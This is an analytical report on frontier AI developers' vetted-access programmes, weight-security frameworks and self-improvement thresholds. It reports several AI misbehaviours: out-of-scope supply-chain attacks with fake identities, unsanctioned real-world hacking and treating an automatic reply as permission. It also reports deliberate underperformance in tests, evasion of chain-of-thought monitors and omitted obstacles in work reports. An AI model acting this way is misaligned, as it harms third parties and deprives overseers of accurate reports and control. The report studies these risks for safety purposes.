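### Astra, Daybreak and Rosalind

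OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, after rating it Critical for cybersecurity. According to Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026), the public version will review code for security flaws and write patches, but it refuses tasks such as writing a proof-of-concept exploit. Defenders write these programs to show that an attacker could use a flaw and to decide what to patch first, but attackers can adapt them for a break-in.

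Vetted defenders can get past many of these refusals through Daybreak, a programme that began in May 2026, as SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI expands Daybreak cybersecurity research program* reports. In August OpenAI split the programme into two tiers, as its *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) describes. Daybreak Blue offers the general-purpose models with safeguards adjusted for defensive work. Daybreak Red offers models given separate cybersecurity training, such as GPT-5.6-Cyber, which OpenAI built on Astra's predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

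OpenAI tested its models on the most sensitive requests, such as help with bypassing logins or combining several exploits. GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95 percent of them, while Sol completed 1.5 percent with the public safeguards and 2 percent under Daybreak Blue. Removing the outer filters barely raised Sol's completion rate because Sol had been trained to refuse these requests.

Astra completes far more of the less extreme requests under Daybreak Blue. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra completed 2.4 percent of requests for proof-of-concept exploits under the public safeguards and 92 percent under Daybreak Blue. For red-teaming, in which defenders attack a system to test it, completion rose from 7.4 to 76.9 percent. Astra completed only 3.5 percent of the most sensitive requests even under Daybreak Blue.

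OpenAI opened access to Astra in stages. A limited set of Daybreak organisations got it first, with paying users to follow within days, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Even those organisations started with the full cybersecurity safeguards that applied to the public. Only a small group of testers could use Astra for advanced security work, and OpenAI planned to extend this access to Daybreak Blue afterwards, as it had announced in *Path to Astra* (2026).

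OpenAI also has two programmes for biologists. Trusted Access for Biology Research relaxes some restrictions on its ordinary models, much as Anthropic's biology programme does. The other gives only approved organisations access to GPT-Rosalind, a separate model built for drug discovery and other life sciences research. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026) describes an initial release to business customers in the United States in April. Eligible organisations elsewhere could join from 11 September.

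| Version | Who can use it | Difference from the public version |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | Everyone | None |
| Claude Mythos 5, cybersecurity | Glasswing partners | No cybersecurity restrictions |
| Claude Mythos 5, biology | A small number of chosen researchers | No biology and chemistry restrictions |
| GPT-6 Astra | Paying users | None |
| GPT-6 Astra under Daybreak Blue | Approved defenders | Looser cybersecurity restrictions |
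| GPT-5.6-Cyber under Daybreak Red | Approved specialists in advanced security research | A separately trained model that refuses much less |
| GPT-Rosalind | Approved life-science organisations | A separate model for biology |

### How the companies vet users

Organisations can apply to OpenAI's Daybreak for their teams, and individuals can apply after verifying their identity. Users make legal declarations and accept limits on what they may use the model for. Since 1 September 2026, OpenAI has also required individual Daybreak accounts to use hardware security keys, small devices needed at login in addition to a password. Individual members who don't switch on the stronger account protection can use the model only under the same safeguards as the public. OpenAI says it is also restricting access for high-risk entities and in high-risk jurisdictions.

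OpenAI decides who can use Rosalind mainly by judging the organisation that applies. The organisation must be doing legitimate research with a clear public benefit, have its own controls against misuse, and limit the model to approved staff on secure systems.

Anthropic started with a list of partners and has added more in consultation with the US government. In June it promised a trusted access programme that would give security organisations a more systematic way to apply.

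OpenAI explains in its *Safety overview* (2026) that it also trained Astra to apply stricter limits to accounts flagged as potentially high-risk. For these accounts, Astra refuses most requests that have both harmless and harmful uses, including many that it would grant to an ordinary customer. OpenAI may also close the account or invite the user to apply for trusted access.

### How vetting changes the likely attackers

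Almost anyone can open an account for the public version, perhaps under a false name, and open another if the developer closes the first. The developer has to assume that some of its millions of users want to break into something, so the filter has to stop dangerous answers no matter who asks.

Suppose the developer then relaxes the filter for 200 security firms with 50 users each. Only those 10,000 people can use this version, and all of them have given their names. They have jobs to lose, and the developer knows whom to contact if one of them does something alarming. A novice with a grudge is unlikely to be among them.

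However, each of these accounts is far more useful to an attacker than a public one. By OpenAI's figures, Astra completes about nine in ten requests for proof-of-concept exploits under Daybreak Blue and about one in forty in public. An attacker who can't get help from the public version has good reason to trick a defender into giving up a login. If thieves take over one account in 5,000 each year, the developer in this example should expect two stolen accounts a year. OpenAI's threat model for Astra includes stolen trusted accounts, and hardware keys make a stolen password much less useful.

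Limiting access to approved firms doesn't stop misuse by their employees, who have both access and a plausible reason to ask for exploits. OpenAI counts use outside the approved scope as a risk and keeps monitoring vetted users, but a request to break into a client's network can look exactly like a request to break into someone else's. The risk also depends heavily on how carefully each firm hires, which was the weak point with Anthropic's contractors.

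Attackers who get past vetting are probably more capable than those it stops. A state or a rich criminal gang could buy a small security company, serve honest clients for a year and then apply for access. So vetting works well against the science graduate Anthropic had in mind for Opus 4, but less well against the well-resourced attackers it worries about with Mythos 5. OpenAI still blocks the highest-risk kinds of help for vetted users of its general-purpose models, which limits what such an attacker would gain.

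### What vetting leaves untouched

Vetting does not prevent the theft of weights. Nachez points out in *Same model, different safeguards* that the safeguards separating Fable 5 from Mythos 5 are a layer Anthropic applies when the model runs, not part of the weights. A thief who copied the weights behind the public product would therefore also have the restricted one. Retraining could also remove Astra's built-in refusals, so both companies have to guard their weights as if no safeguards existed.

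A test by the UK AI Security Institute gives some idea of what a thief would gain. The institute switched off the models' safeguards and asked them to take control of the research section of a simulated company network, which had strong defences and no planted route in. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra and the newer GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every completed run, at median costs of $429 and $168 respectively, while GPT-5.6 Sol always failed. The network had automated protection but no security staff to notice and respond. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* adds that a setup error let the models start further inside the network than intended. The result is therefore weak evidence about attacks on a real company with an alert security team, but it shows a large advance over Sol.

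Vetting also doesn't help if someone jailbreaks the public version, because the restricted abilities are still there behind its filter. Anthropic reported that outsiders spent more than 1,000 hours on Fable 5 in a bug bounty without finding a universal jailbreak, though the UK institute made progress towards one in a short test. Four outside firms found no jailbreak of Astra that met OpenAI's criteria for severity. But OpenAI's own searchers, who could read the model's private reasoning and the internal safeguard rules as outsiders can't, found new jailbreaks that produced help with exploits. The company then added countermeasures. Even with that difference in access, the outside firms' failure to find a jailbreak is weak evidence of how many exist.

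The model may also cause harm on its own, even if the user is honest. The UK institute switched off the cybersecurity classifiers on a pre-release version of Astra and tested it in a simulation for supply-chain attacks, in which an attacker plants malicious code in software that other people rely on. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that Astra carried out a complete attack on software outside the scope of its task in 29.2 percent of runs, compared with 6.3 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol and none for GPT-5.5. Astra created false identities to deceive developers and posted comments from fake accounts to dispute accurate security reviews.

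The institute then rewrote the instructions to state that only certain local systems were in scope, but Astra still occasionally attacked other systems. Astra often asked for permission first and received an automatic reply telling it to use its best judgement. Sometimes it treated this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automatic. An honest defender who gives a vague answer to an agent like this could be responsible for an attack.

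This finding is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's tests, which suggested that Astra was safer than Sol. OpenAI gave both models very hard hacking tasks and watched whether they would attack the surrounding security systems instead. Sol tried to in 56 percent of tests, and Astra never did. But OpenAI modelled this test on the break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in which its agents had done much the same thing. Astra may have become reliable in similar situations without becoming reliable in general. OpenAI later added to its system card that finding no failures in its tests does not establish reliability in other settings.

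The institute's result has its own weakness, because Astra may have noticed that it was in a simulation and behaved differently. The institute had also switched off classifiers meant to block the behaviour it observed. But models have behaved similarly outside simulations. In another of the institute's tests, Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol took 19 unsanctioned actions, including attacks on real people and organisations, according to Pinsent Masons' *UK security body confirms ‘unprompted’ cyber attacks by AI agents*. The institute knew of no resulting harm.

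Looser safeguards could make this danger worse, because a filter that blocks users' hacking requests may also stop some hacking that the model starts on its own. OpenAI acknowledges that reducing safeguards increases the risk from both misalignment and misuse. It advises Daybreak customers to keep agents in a sandbox, define which systems they may touch, and have a separate reviewer check risky actions beforehand. It also monitors Astra for misaligned behaviour in most of its products and can pause a task, but the monitor runs while the agent is working and may act too late.

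### Who gets shut out, and who decides

Many defenders don't have access to the less restricted versions. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported in August that many were frustrated by high refusal rates across the leading models. A volunteer who maintains popular software may face the same attackers as Microsoft, but has no security department and little time to apply for access. The reported limit on Mythos 5.1 also excluded every defender outside the United States.

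Both companies acknowledge that they block too much. OpenAI expected Astra's safeguards to cause more friction at launch than it ultimately wants, and plans to widen access through Daybreak. Anthropic set Fable 5's classifiers cautiously to release the model sooner, and argues that an answer from Opus 4.8 is far better than a refusal. An Anthropic representative told TechSpot that this was the most workable approach the company considered.

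Defenders without access still benefit when a Glasswing partner finds a flaw in a web browser and the maker fixes it, because everyone who installs the update is safer. But nobody in Glasswing is likely to examine the custom software of a small water company. OpenAI justifies Daybreak by arguing that defenders have little time before attackers can launch fully autonomous attacks. If so, a defender who waits months for approval loses much of the advantage the programme was meant to give.

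Tiering also gives the developer a lot of power over other businesses. Anthropic gave some of the world's largest technology companies an early look at flaws in their own software, while their smaller competitors had to wait. The US government helps decide who gets access next. The AI developers have responded by letting more people apply and stating what they look for. OpenAI says it wants to make its best models widely available to defenders, and its criteria for Rosalind are public. This is better than choosing partners in private, but a test like "clear public benefit" leaves most of the judgement to OpenAI, and a rejected applicant would have little basis for challenging the decision.

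Dangerous abilities can also spread from one tier to another. An exploit that an approved researcher writes with Mythos 5 also works for anyone who copies it. A company's internal barriers can fail too, as Anthropic's did when contractors got into Mythos Preview. The companies reply that they don't rely on vetting alone, and that they keep monitoring after a customer gets access.

Anthropic stores all traffic on Mythos-class models for 30 days, including traffic that passes through other companies' platforms, so that it can spot attacks spread over many requests. Customers lose some privacy, but if the company finds that someone stole an approved login, it can review the thief's requests from the previous 30 days. OpenAI has promised some customers that it will keep none of their data. Its monitoring for misaligned behaviour respects that promise, so OpenAI can't always explain in detail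 why it stopped a task.

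## Google DeepMind: a required level of security for each dangerous capability

Vetting customers can't prevent the theft of a model's weights. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) addresses this risk by pairing each dangerous capability with a security level based on RAND's scale. Google can then use a model's capabilities to determine which attackers its security should keep away from the weights.

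Google calls its capability thresholds critical capability levels. To set one, it traces the main ways a model could lead to severe harm and works out the minimum abilities the model would need. Version 3.1 of the framework, from April 2026, has five:

| Critical capability level | What the model does | Security level | Google's reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear uplift, level 1 | Helps attackers with low to medium resources enough to add severe expected harm | 2+ | Theft could be very damaging, but the attackers who would gain most are unlikely to be capable thieves |
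| Cyber uplift, level 1 | Helps with high-impact cyberattacks enough to add severe expected harm | 2+ | States may want the model, but automated defences and social adaptation would limit the damage |
| Harmful manipulation, level 1 (exploratory) | Substantially changes people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings | 2+ | The harm comes more slowly, and society can defend itself |
| Machine learning research, acceleration level 1 | Speeds up AI progress | 3 | A thief could advance to more powerful models, but would lack the systems around the model |
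| Machine learning research, automation level 1 | Replaces research teams | 4 | A thief with enough computing power could soon have far more dangerous AI |

Google added level 2+ to RAND's scale. It builds on SL2 with measures against insiders and well-resourced groups outside government. The measures include background checks, a dedicated insider-risk team and testers who imitate advanced hacking groups. RAND doesn't expect a company to withstand these attackers until SL3, so 2+ addresses some of the same threats as SL3 with less demanding protection.

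Google adopts RAND's goals for each level but not its lists of concrete measures, which RAND did not intend as a standard for compliance. Google therefore decides which measures are enough to reach level 3. The levels are also only recommendations, so Google can accept weaker protection if it judges it adequate, for example because it matches what other developers give to similar models. Google can also decide that the benefits of publishing the weights outweigh the risks.

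### The two research levels

A model reaches acceleration level 1 if its use in developing AI has already made progress in the field substantially faster than it was in the past. Google recommends security level 3 for such a model, which should stop a team of ten experienced hackers or an insider. A model reaches automation level 1 if it can "fully automate the work of any team of researchers at Google" whose job is to make AI more capable, at roughly the same total cost. Google recommends security level 4 for this, which should withstand most operations by states.

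The recommendations differ because the weights alone would be more useful to a thief for some models than for others. Google expects acceleration to come from models built into a company's tools and working methods, which a thief wouldn't have. This weakens the case for security measures that slow down its own researchers. A model that can replace a whole team depends much less on those tools and methods. Google warns that anyone with such a model and enough computing power could quickly reach abilities well beyond its other thresholds, and that this could be catastrophic if nobody could defend against the result. It therefore recommends exceptional security for these models, even if that substantially slows innovation.

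The acceleration level is awkward to use in a security rule because it is defined by something that has already happened. If Google waited for clear evidence that progress had sped up, the model responsible would have spent months under weaker protection. It would also be hard to tell how much of the speed-up came from the model rather than from new chips or extra staff.

The automation level depends partly on price. Suppose a research team costs $5 million a year and agents can do all its work for $20 million. The model falls short of the level, but would reach it with the same abilities if the cost of running the agents fell by three quarters. A state that badly wanted the research might pay the $20 million, so the weights could be worth stealing well before the model met Google's definition.

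### Why theft matters more than public misuse

Someone who wants a biological weapon may need only a series of answers, but building more powerful AI takes a large amount of research and the chips to test it. Anyone doing that research through Google's service would have to run many agents for a long time on accounts that Google can monitor, limit or close. If they stole the model's weights instead, only their own supply of chips would limit them. Google noted in 2025 that most of its threat models for AI research involve well-resourced attackers, who are also best able to use stolen weights.

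Security doesn't address every danger from automated research, however. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) identifies four main ones:

- Malicious actors could develop dangerous AI more easily.
- Developers could come to rely on untrustworthy AI assistants that subtly subvert their work.
- Large differences in research automation could destabilise relations between countries or concentrate economic power.
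- AI progress could become too fast for human oversight.

Protecting a model's weights helps most against people outside Google. Even if no one steals the weights, an AI assistant could subvert Google's research, and progress could outpace oversight.

When a model reaches a research level, Google staff must prepare a safety case before releasing it publicly or deploying it internally for high-risk uses. A safety case is a reasoned argument that safeguards have reduced the risk of severe harm to an acceptable level. High-risk uses include automating machine learning research and building internal security systems. The safeguards may include monitoring, audits, limits on what the model can access, and training that improves its alignment.

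Google can continue developing the model without the safety case, but it needs adequate security for the weights because a thief can steal even an unreleased model. This security also guards against a model copying itself out of Google's systems.

### What changed in April 2026

Version 3.0 of the policy, Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025), already had both research levels, with the same wording and recommended security. It recommended only SL2 for weapons, cyberattacks and manipulation. In version 3.1, Google raised these to 2+ to protect against insiders and groups outside government. It also added tampering with the weights to the threats its security should prevent.

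*Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) explained that version 3.0 extended safety cases to large-scale internal deployments of models at the research levels. Version 3.1 refers to "high-risk" deployments instead. Risk is a better test than scale, because a single agent with permission to rewrite Google's access controls could do far more damage than thousands of employees drafting emails with a chatbot. But it leaves Google to judge which deployments are high-risk.

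The main addition is the tracked capability level, a lower threshold for harm that is significant but not severe. One such level covers stealth and situational awareness. A model reaches it if it can learn enough about its circumstances and evade basic oversight well enough that, without further safeguards, Google can't rule out the model significantly undermining human control. Version 3.0 had nearly the same definition, but only as an illustration with no conditions attached. Google now has to assess the risk periodically, including from high-risk internal use, and add safeguards if the risk is unacceptable. One possible safeguard is to monitor the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers or acts.

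Version 3.0 also illustrated a higher level, at which a model could undermine control even while Google monitored its written reasoning. Version 3.1 has no equivalent, and it has no tracked level for research ability itself, such as the ability to do half of a team's work.

Both versions do include an alert threshold for research, which should warn Google when a model might reach a critical level before the next full assessment. For most dangers, Google has to allow for outsiders who try harder than its own testers to draw out a model's abilities. But it doesn't expect anyone to put much more effort into machine learning research than it does, so there it can also use its own rate of progress as evidence.

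### What one company gains by acting alone

Google argues that its recommended security levels will be "of limited social utility" unless the whole frontier AI field adopts them, and it repeats this point for security level 4.

The argument is strongest when several companies have equally capable models and a thief needs only one. Suppose four such companies each have an independent 10 percent chance of losing their weights each year. The chance of at least one theft is 1 − 0.9⁴, or about 34 percent. If Google alone cuts its risk to 1 percent, the total falls only to about 28 percent, and it falls less if the thieves turn to the other three companies. If all four cut their risk to 1 percent, the total falls to about 4 percent.

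But this assumes that a thief could steal a similar model from another company. If Google were the first to build a model that could replace its research teams, strong security would deny that model to everyone else until a second company caught up. Even a few months could matter a great deal with a technology that speeds up its own development. Acting alone is therefore most valuable to the company that crosses the threshold first, which also has to decide before the others do. Strong security also protects against some threats regardless of what competitors do. A disgruntled Google employee can't walk into another company and take its model, and no other company can stop a Google model from copying itself to outside computers.

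A better reason to want collective action is that if strict security slows down a careful company, a careless one may overtake it and build the model that thieves most want. This is a good argument for rules that bind every developer, but it doesn't show that the leading company should wait for them. Anthropic's current policy also separates the company's own plans from what it recommends for the industry.

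Google's exception for matching other developers' security makes the problem worse. If every company had the same exception, each could cite the others as evidence that its own security was adequate, and none would have to improve. OpenAI's similar clause at least requires it to stay more protective than the competitor.

Developers are also not close to adopting the higher security level collectively. Only six of the twelve policies that METR compared treat automated AI research as a separate threat. The other six developers would first need to set a threshold for AI research before they could tie the higher security level to it.

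### Gemini 3 Pro

In November 2025 Google concluded that Gemini 3 Pro had reached neither research level. Its main evidence was the model's results on RE-Bench, a set of seven research engineering tasks that take people several hours each. Google left out two tasks that required internet access.

For each of the other five tasks, Google simulated an agent with 32 hours, split into 16 two-hour attempts. It ran 24 attempts, repeatedly drew samples of 16 from them and took the best score in each sample. For one task, it used the average score instead, because the agent couldn't see its scores and therefore couldn't have picked its best attempt. Google then compared the results with a human-written solution.

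Gemini 3 Pro scored about the same as the earlier Gemini 2.5 models on three tasks and roughly twice as high on the other two, which were about scaling laws (how a model's performance changes with its size and training) and making a training program run faster. Google DeepMind judged the overall score to be "substantially below the alert threshold".

Google inferred from the low score that the model could neither replace a research team nor substantially speed up AI progress. This is reasonable, since a model that struggles with short, well-defined tasks probably can't run a research programme. Google could have inferred much less from a high score, because the tasks cover only a narrow part of what its researchers do.

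Outside testers examined whether the model could sabotage AI research if Google used it internally. They found it was better at this than earlier Gemini models but didn't consistently succeed at complex, multi-step sabotage. In Google's own tests, it solved 3 of 11 situational awareness challenges and 1 of 4 stealth challenges.

### Gemini 4 Argon

Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September 2026 and initially limited it to trusted cybersecurity partners. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) finds no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research, and finds that some parts of the work are becoming automated while humans remain involved. Both findings suggest that Argon falls short of the research levels.

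thezvi, in *Gemini 4 Argon*, quotes the thresholds that Google can't rule out the model approaching if it had no safeguards. They are the critical levels for cyberattacks and biological weapons and the tracked level for stealth and situational awareness. Neither research level is among them.

Google's engineers already use Argon for debugging, moving large codebases and designing algorithms, according to *What is Gemini 4 Argon* in The Indian Express. Their research overall may still be only a little faster. If coding takes up 30 percent of a research project and agents make it three times as fast, the project still takes 80 percent as long as before, because the other 70 percent is work that the agents haven't sped up, such as waiting for training runs and deciding what to try next.

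For Argon, Google added a broad assessment of how far it has automated its own research. This assessment is much closer to what the two levels describe than a score on five tasks is, but it is harder for outsiders to check. thezvi sees a move towards overall judgements like this, which he thinks work well in a company with a strong safety culture and fail completely in one that only wants to look safe. He considers the three leading developers' practical decisions reasonable so far.

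He also reports that Argon is much more aware of being tested, though it is unclear how much this affects the results. Argon can often evade monitoring of its chain of thought when it has a reason to, but doing so makes it worse at hard tasks. The tracked level therefore matters for Google's internal use of Argon, even if the model is well short of automating research.

### What Google discloses about its own security

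Google DeepMind protects its models with company-wide security infrastructure and its Secure AI Framework, which builds defences into every layer from the data to the finished application. It also hires or assigns testers to try to break in, and improves its systems based on what they find. Google says its security may often exceed the levels it recommends.

The framework doesn't state which security level Google has reached or include any results from the break-in tests. The measures listed under levels 2+, 3 and 4 are only examples of what each level "may include". The framework therefore shows which attackers Google thinks a developer should withstand, but not whether Google could withstand them. If a model reaches a critical level and poses a serious risk that Google hasn't dealt with, the company aims to share relevant information with governments, but it makes no similar commitment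 to inform the public.

The most relevant recommendation for Argon is security level 2+, since the model may be close to the cyber and biological thresholds. A later model that could replace research teams would call for level 4, with better-isolated weights and more secure data centres. Google applies some safeguards before a model reaches a threshold, but it may choose the specific measures only when the model gets there. That can work for a filter, which a company can update quickly, but changes to data centres take much longer. The alert threshold gives Google some warning, but Google designed it to cover the time until the next assessment, which may be much shorter than the time it takes to build level 4 protection.

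## OpenAI's self-improvement category: when a model counts as a research engineer

A model reaches "High", the lower threshold in OpenAI's self-improvement category, when it helps the company as much as giving every researcher a capable, mid-career research engineer as an assistant would. Google instead defines its two research levels by the pace of AI progress and the teams a model can replace. OpenAI first released a model that reached High, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November 2026. Two months earlier, OpenAI had announced an "automated research intern" while rating the original GPT-6 Astra below High.

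### What High and Critical require

OpenAI made self-improvement a separate category in April 2025. It had previously grouped self-improvement with a model's ability to survive and copy itself. It separated them because a rapid acceleration in AI capabilities would be hard to track and perhaps impossible to undo, and because self-improvement requires different tests.

To decide whether a model reaches High, OpenAI compares it with how its researchers worked in 2024. If OpenAI instead compared each model with the tools its researchers had the year before, a series of modest improvements could add up to a large one without any single model reaching High. The threshold is also based on how much a model helps researchers, not on how much it speeds up research. Help with coding may barely speed up research as a whole, so a model could reach High well before it met Google's acceleration level.

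For a model rated High in self-improvement, OpenAI requires security controls that meet its High standard, and it wants them in place during development. It lists no other safeguards. A model rated High for cybersecurity also needs protection against misuse before release and against misalignment before large-scale internal use. The lighter requirement fits OpenAI's view of High as an early milestone, a sign that self-improvement may be starting to accelerate. By the time a model reaches High, OpenAI wants to have made significant progress on the security and safety research it will need at Critical.

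A model reaches the Critical level when it can fully automate AI research, and either of two indicators is enough to establish this. The leading indicator is "a superhuman research-scientist agent". The lagging indicator is a model that causes a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and sustains that pace for several months. If a model reaches this level, OpenAI must halt development until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard.

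### How late the fivefold test would sound the alarm

OpenAI gives the step from its reasoning model o1 to the later o3 as an example of a generation, and four weeks as an example of the faster pace. This implies that the same step took about 20 weeks in 2024. OpenAI doesn't say how many months count as "several". If it means three, the model will have produced about three generations before it meets the definition, or 15 months of progress at the 2024 pace; six months would make that six and a half generations, or two and a half years of progress.

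*OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, an essay of May 2026, makes the same calculation for six months and rounds the answer up from two and a half years to about three. The calculation assumes that research jumps straight to five times its normal pace. If research instead sped up steadily over a year, that year would average three times the normal pace and add three more years of progress. The threshold would then be met after 18 months, with five and a half years of progress already made. The essay prefers a twofold speed-up, which it attributes to Anthropic and which would bring one year of progress in six months.

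The delay matters less if the leading indicator comes first. The essay seems too harsh in dismissing that indicator on the grounds that it is too late to act once an agent is better than the best human researchers. Experiments need computing power and time, so an agent could be superhuman for a while before the pace of research changed much. OpenAI also requires extra safeguards for a model that it merely forecasts will reach Critical. But its framework has no test for a superhuman research scientist, which makes the forecast hard to check.

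### How OpenAI tests for High

OpenAI uses five tests, which it introduced with GPT-5.6 Sol in July 2026. Models had nearly mastered one of the older tests, and another turned out to contain problems that nobody could solve under the test conditions. OpenAI describes the current ones in its system card for GPT-6 Astra:

| Test | What the agent has to do | How OpenAI scores it |
|---|---|---|
| Internal Research Debugging | Find and fix 41 real bugs from OpenAI's experiments, which took experienced researchers hours to days | Share of bugs solved |
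| KernelGen 1P | Write fast low-level programs for OpenAI's own chips | Correctness, and speed compared with a baseline |
| NanoGPT | Train a small language model to a set quality as fast as possible on one chip | Share of the baseline training time saved |
| PostTrainBench Lite | Improve a small open model at a given task, with one chip and five hours | Share of the gap closed between the raw model and a version already trained to follow instructions |
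| MLE-Bench Revised | Solve 72 problems in the style of machine learning competitions | Rank among strong reference solutions |

The NanoGPT score is the percentage by which the agent cuts the baseline's time, so an agent that cuts 60 minutes to 30 scores 50 percent. The best human solution scores 72.38 percent, which would cut the 60 minutes to under 17. In PostTrainBench Lite, a raw model might get 20 percent of a set of maths problems right and the instruction-trained version 60 percent. An agent that raised the raw model to 50 percent would score 0.75, because it closed 30 of the 40 percentage points between them. Another model checks for cheating, such as training on the test questions, and gives a zero to any agent that cheats.

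GPT-6 Astra scored 78.05 percent on debugging, which matches 32 of the 41 bugs. It beat Sol but scored below the level that OpenAI treats as a sign of High capability. OpenAI expects debugging to be an early indicator because it takes a lot of searching through code and logs but no new infrastructure. The test also includes six tasks in which the agent must notice misaligned behaviour or a faulty training environment without being told what to look for. Astra also beat Sol on NanoGPT, though OpenAI cautions that tuning a small training run doesn't show that a model could design and operate a very large one.

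All five tests measure skill, but OpenAI defines High by a model's effect on its researchers. A model could do well on the tests and save researchers little time, or fail many of them and still save a lot of time on routine coding. Although OpenAI's ratings aren't supposed to rest on scores alone, the self-improvement part of Astra's card describes only these tests.

A low score is also weaker evidence if a model can hide its ability. When OpenAI pushed Astra to evade its monitors, Astra could deliberately do badly in tests without the monitors detecting it. OpenAI's framework allows for this by treating the model as if it had achieved the highest score it plausibly could. Everyday use is another check, since a model that hid its skill in a test would also have to hide it from the engineers who work with it all day.

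### GPT-6.2 Astra reaches High

For a year and a half, OpenAI rated every model it released below High in this category. In the first system card under the 2025 framework, OpenAI rated o3 and o4-mini below High in all three categories. In OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), none of the three models reached High for self-improvement, although all three counted as High for biology and cybersecurity.

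OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on 17 November, rates GPT-6.2 Astra as High in the self-improvement category but not GPT-6.2 Sol, as EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) also reported. According to thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI calls Astra its first "externally released" model at this level, so an unreleased model may have reached it earlier.

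OpenAI used the same five tests. thezvi calls the improvement on NanoGPT a huge jump and praises OpenAI for admitting the result. He doesn't think the tests alone give a great picture, but considers them good enough alongside the company's experience of using the model. He also notes that the two GPT-6.2 models scored very close together on OpenAI's version of a general capability index, which combines many tests. Only one of them reached High, so a model's overall ability may be a poor guide to its rating in this category.

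The rating added almost no new requirements, because OpenAI also rated GPT-6.2 Astra High for biology and Critical for cybersecurity, and the High rating for biology already required the same standard of security. OpenAI did expand its monitoring for misalignment and strengthen the containment of its internal training and testing. These steps are "not nothing" in thezvi's view, but he doubts they would be enough if it mattered most.

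OpenAI's new threat model shows why security alone is poorly suited to this category. A research agent could alter test results, produce unsuitable training data, plant weaknesses in research software, or mislead researchers about an experiment. Such work might look ordinary and cause no immediate harm, but OpenAI could later rely on it to judge whether another model is safe. OpenAI also considers research agents that obtain login credentials or copy model weights, and security helps much more against those.

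Both GPT-6.2 models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when they reported on their work, which makes the first danger more realistic. Suppose an agent can't load a fifth of the data for an experiment, runs it on the rest and reports only the final score. A researcher who reads the report but not the logs will draw the wrong conclusion, even though the agent didn't intend any sabotage. In some tests, GPT-6.2 Astra was also better than its predecessor at evading monitors of its written reasoning.

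### An intern below the level of an engineer

OpenAI's announcement of an AI research intern in September 2026 seems to conflict with its rating of GPT-6 Astra that month. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*, OpenAI said it had met its goal, set the previous autumn, of a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher several days. Its next goal is an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Axios reported that other models had a significant role in supervising Astra's training, a first for OpenAI.

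The two statements are compatible as worded. An intern who can complete some clearly specified tasks is less useful than an experienced engineer, who can take a vague request, work out what the researcher needs and notice when the plan is wrong. OpenAI also claimed only that the system can do such tasks, whereas High requires a benefit equivalent to giving every researcher an assistant.

However, the comparison with one engineer is less clear because a model can run as many copies as the available chips allow. Suppose a researcher does five days of work in a week, and an ideal engineer who needed no supervision would raise that to ten. She could instead spend the whole week supervising agents. Each agent takes on a task that would have taken her five days, she needs one day to specify and check it, and half of the attempts fail. She can supervise five tasks a week, and the successful ones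 would have taken her 12.5 days on average, so the agents help her more than the engineer would, even though they are much less reliable.

The result is sensitive to the assumptions. If only three attempts in ten succeed, she gets 7.5 days of work and would be better off with the engineer. She would also need a steady supply of well-defined tasks and enough computing power to run them all. Whether OpenAI's intern counted as High therefore depends on success rates and checking times inside the company, which the five tests don't measure.

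OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra High less than eleven weeks after it published the rating for GPT-6 Astra. This suggests its systems were already near the threshold when it announced the intern. The intern may also have been more capable than the public version of Astra. OpenAI's promise to publish its results covers only major deployments, so outsiders can't rely on the ratings of released models to know what its researchers are working with.

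### The criticism of May 2026

The essay also argues that OpenAI's terms are too vague to test and that OpenAI alone decides whether a model has met them. OpenAI doesn't define a generational improvement or say how to tell whether two improvements are equivalent. The essay adds that progress is hard to measure even with good data. The research organisation Epoch AI estimates how long training methods take to become twice as efficient, and its 95 percent confidence interval runs from 4.5 to 14.3 months, roughly a threefold range. The essay concludes that a fivefold speed-up lasting several months might already be within the margin of error.

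A lasting fivefold change should eventually be detectable, because it is larger than a threefold uncertainty. But OpenAI has to recognise it within months, perhaps from only two or three new models, and the uncertainty over such a short period is probably much larger.

The lagging indicator counts only progress that the model itself causes, and the cause of progress is even harder to establish. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* reports that OpenAI's base models improved much faster in 2026, which the company attributes mainly to long-term investment in research and computing power, and only partly to automation. OpenAI may well be right, but a company that wanted to avoid a halt could say the same about a fivefold speed-up, and the definition would be little help to outsiders trying to prove it wrong.

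According to the essay, self-improvement was the only tracked category without an outside evaluator in the system card for GPT-5.5. In OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra, too, SecureBio tested the model's biological abilities and the security company Irregular tested its hacking, but the self-improvement results all come from OpenAI. The closest outside evidence is in the biology section, where SecureBio asked agents to rebuild biological AI models from published papers. A version of Astra without the usual refusals reached 83 percent of the published performance across six tasks, compared with 69 percent for Sol. These tasks are real machine learning work, but SecureBio wasn't testing for the self-improvement threshold.

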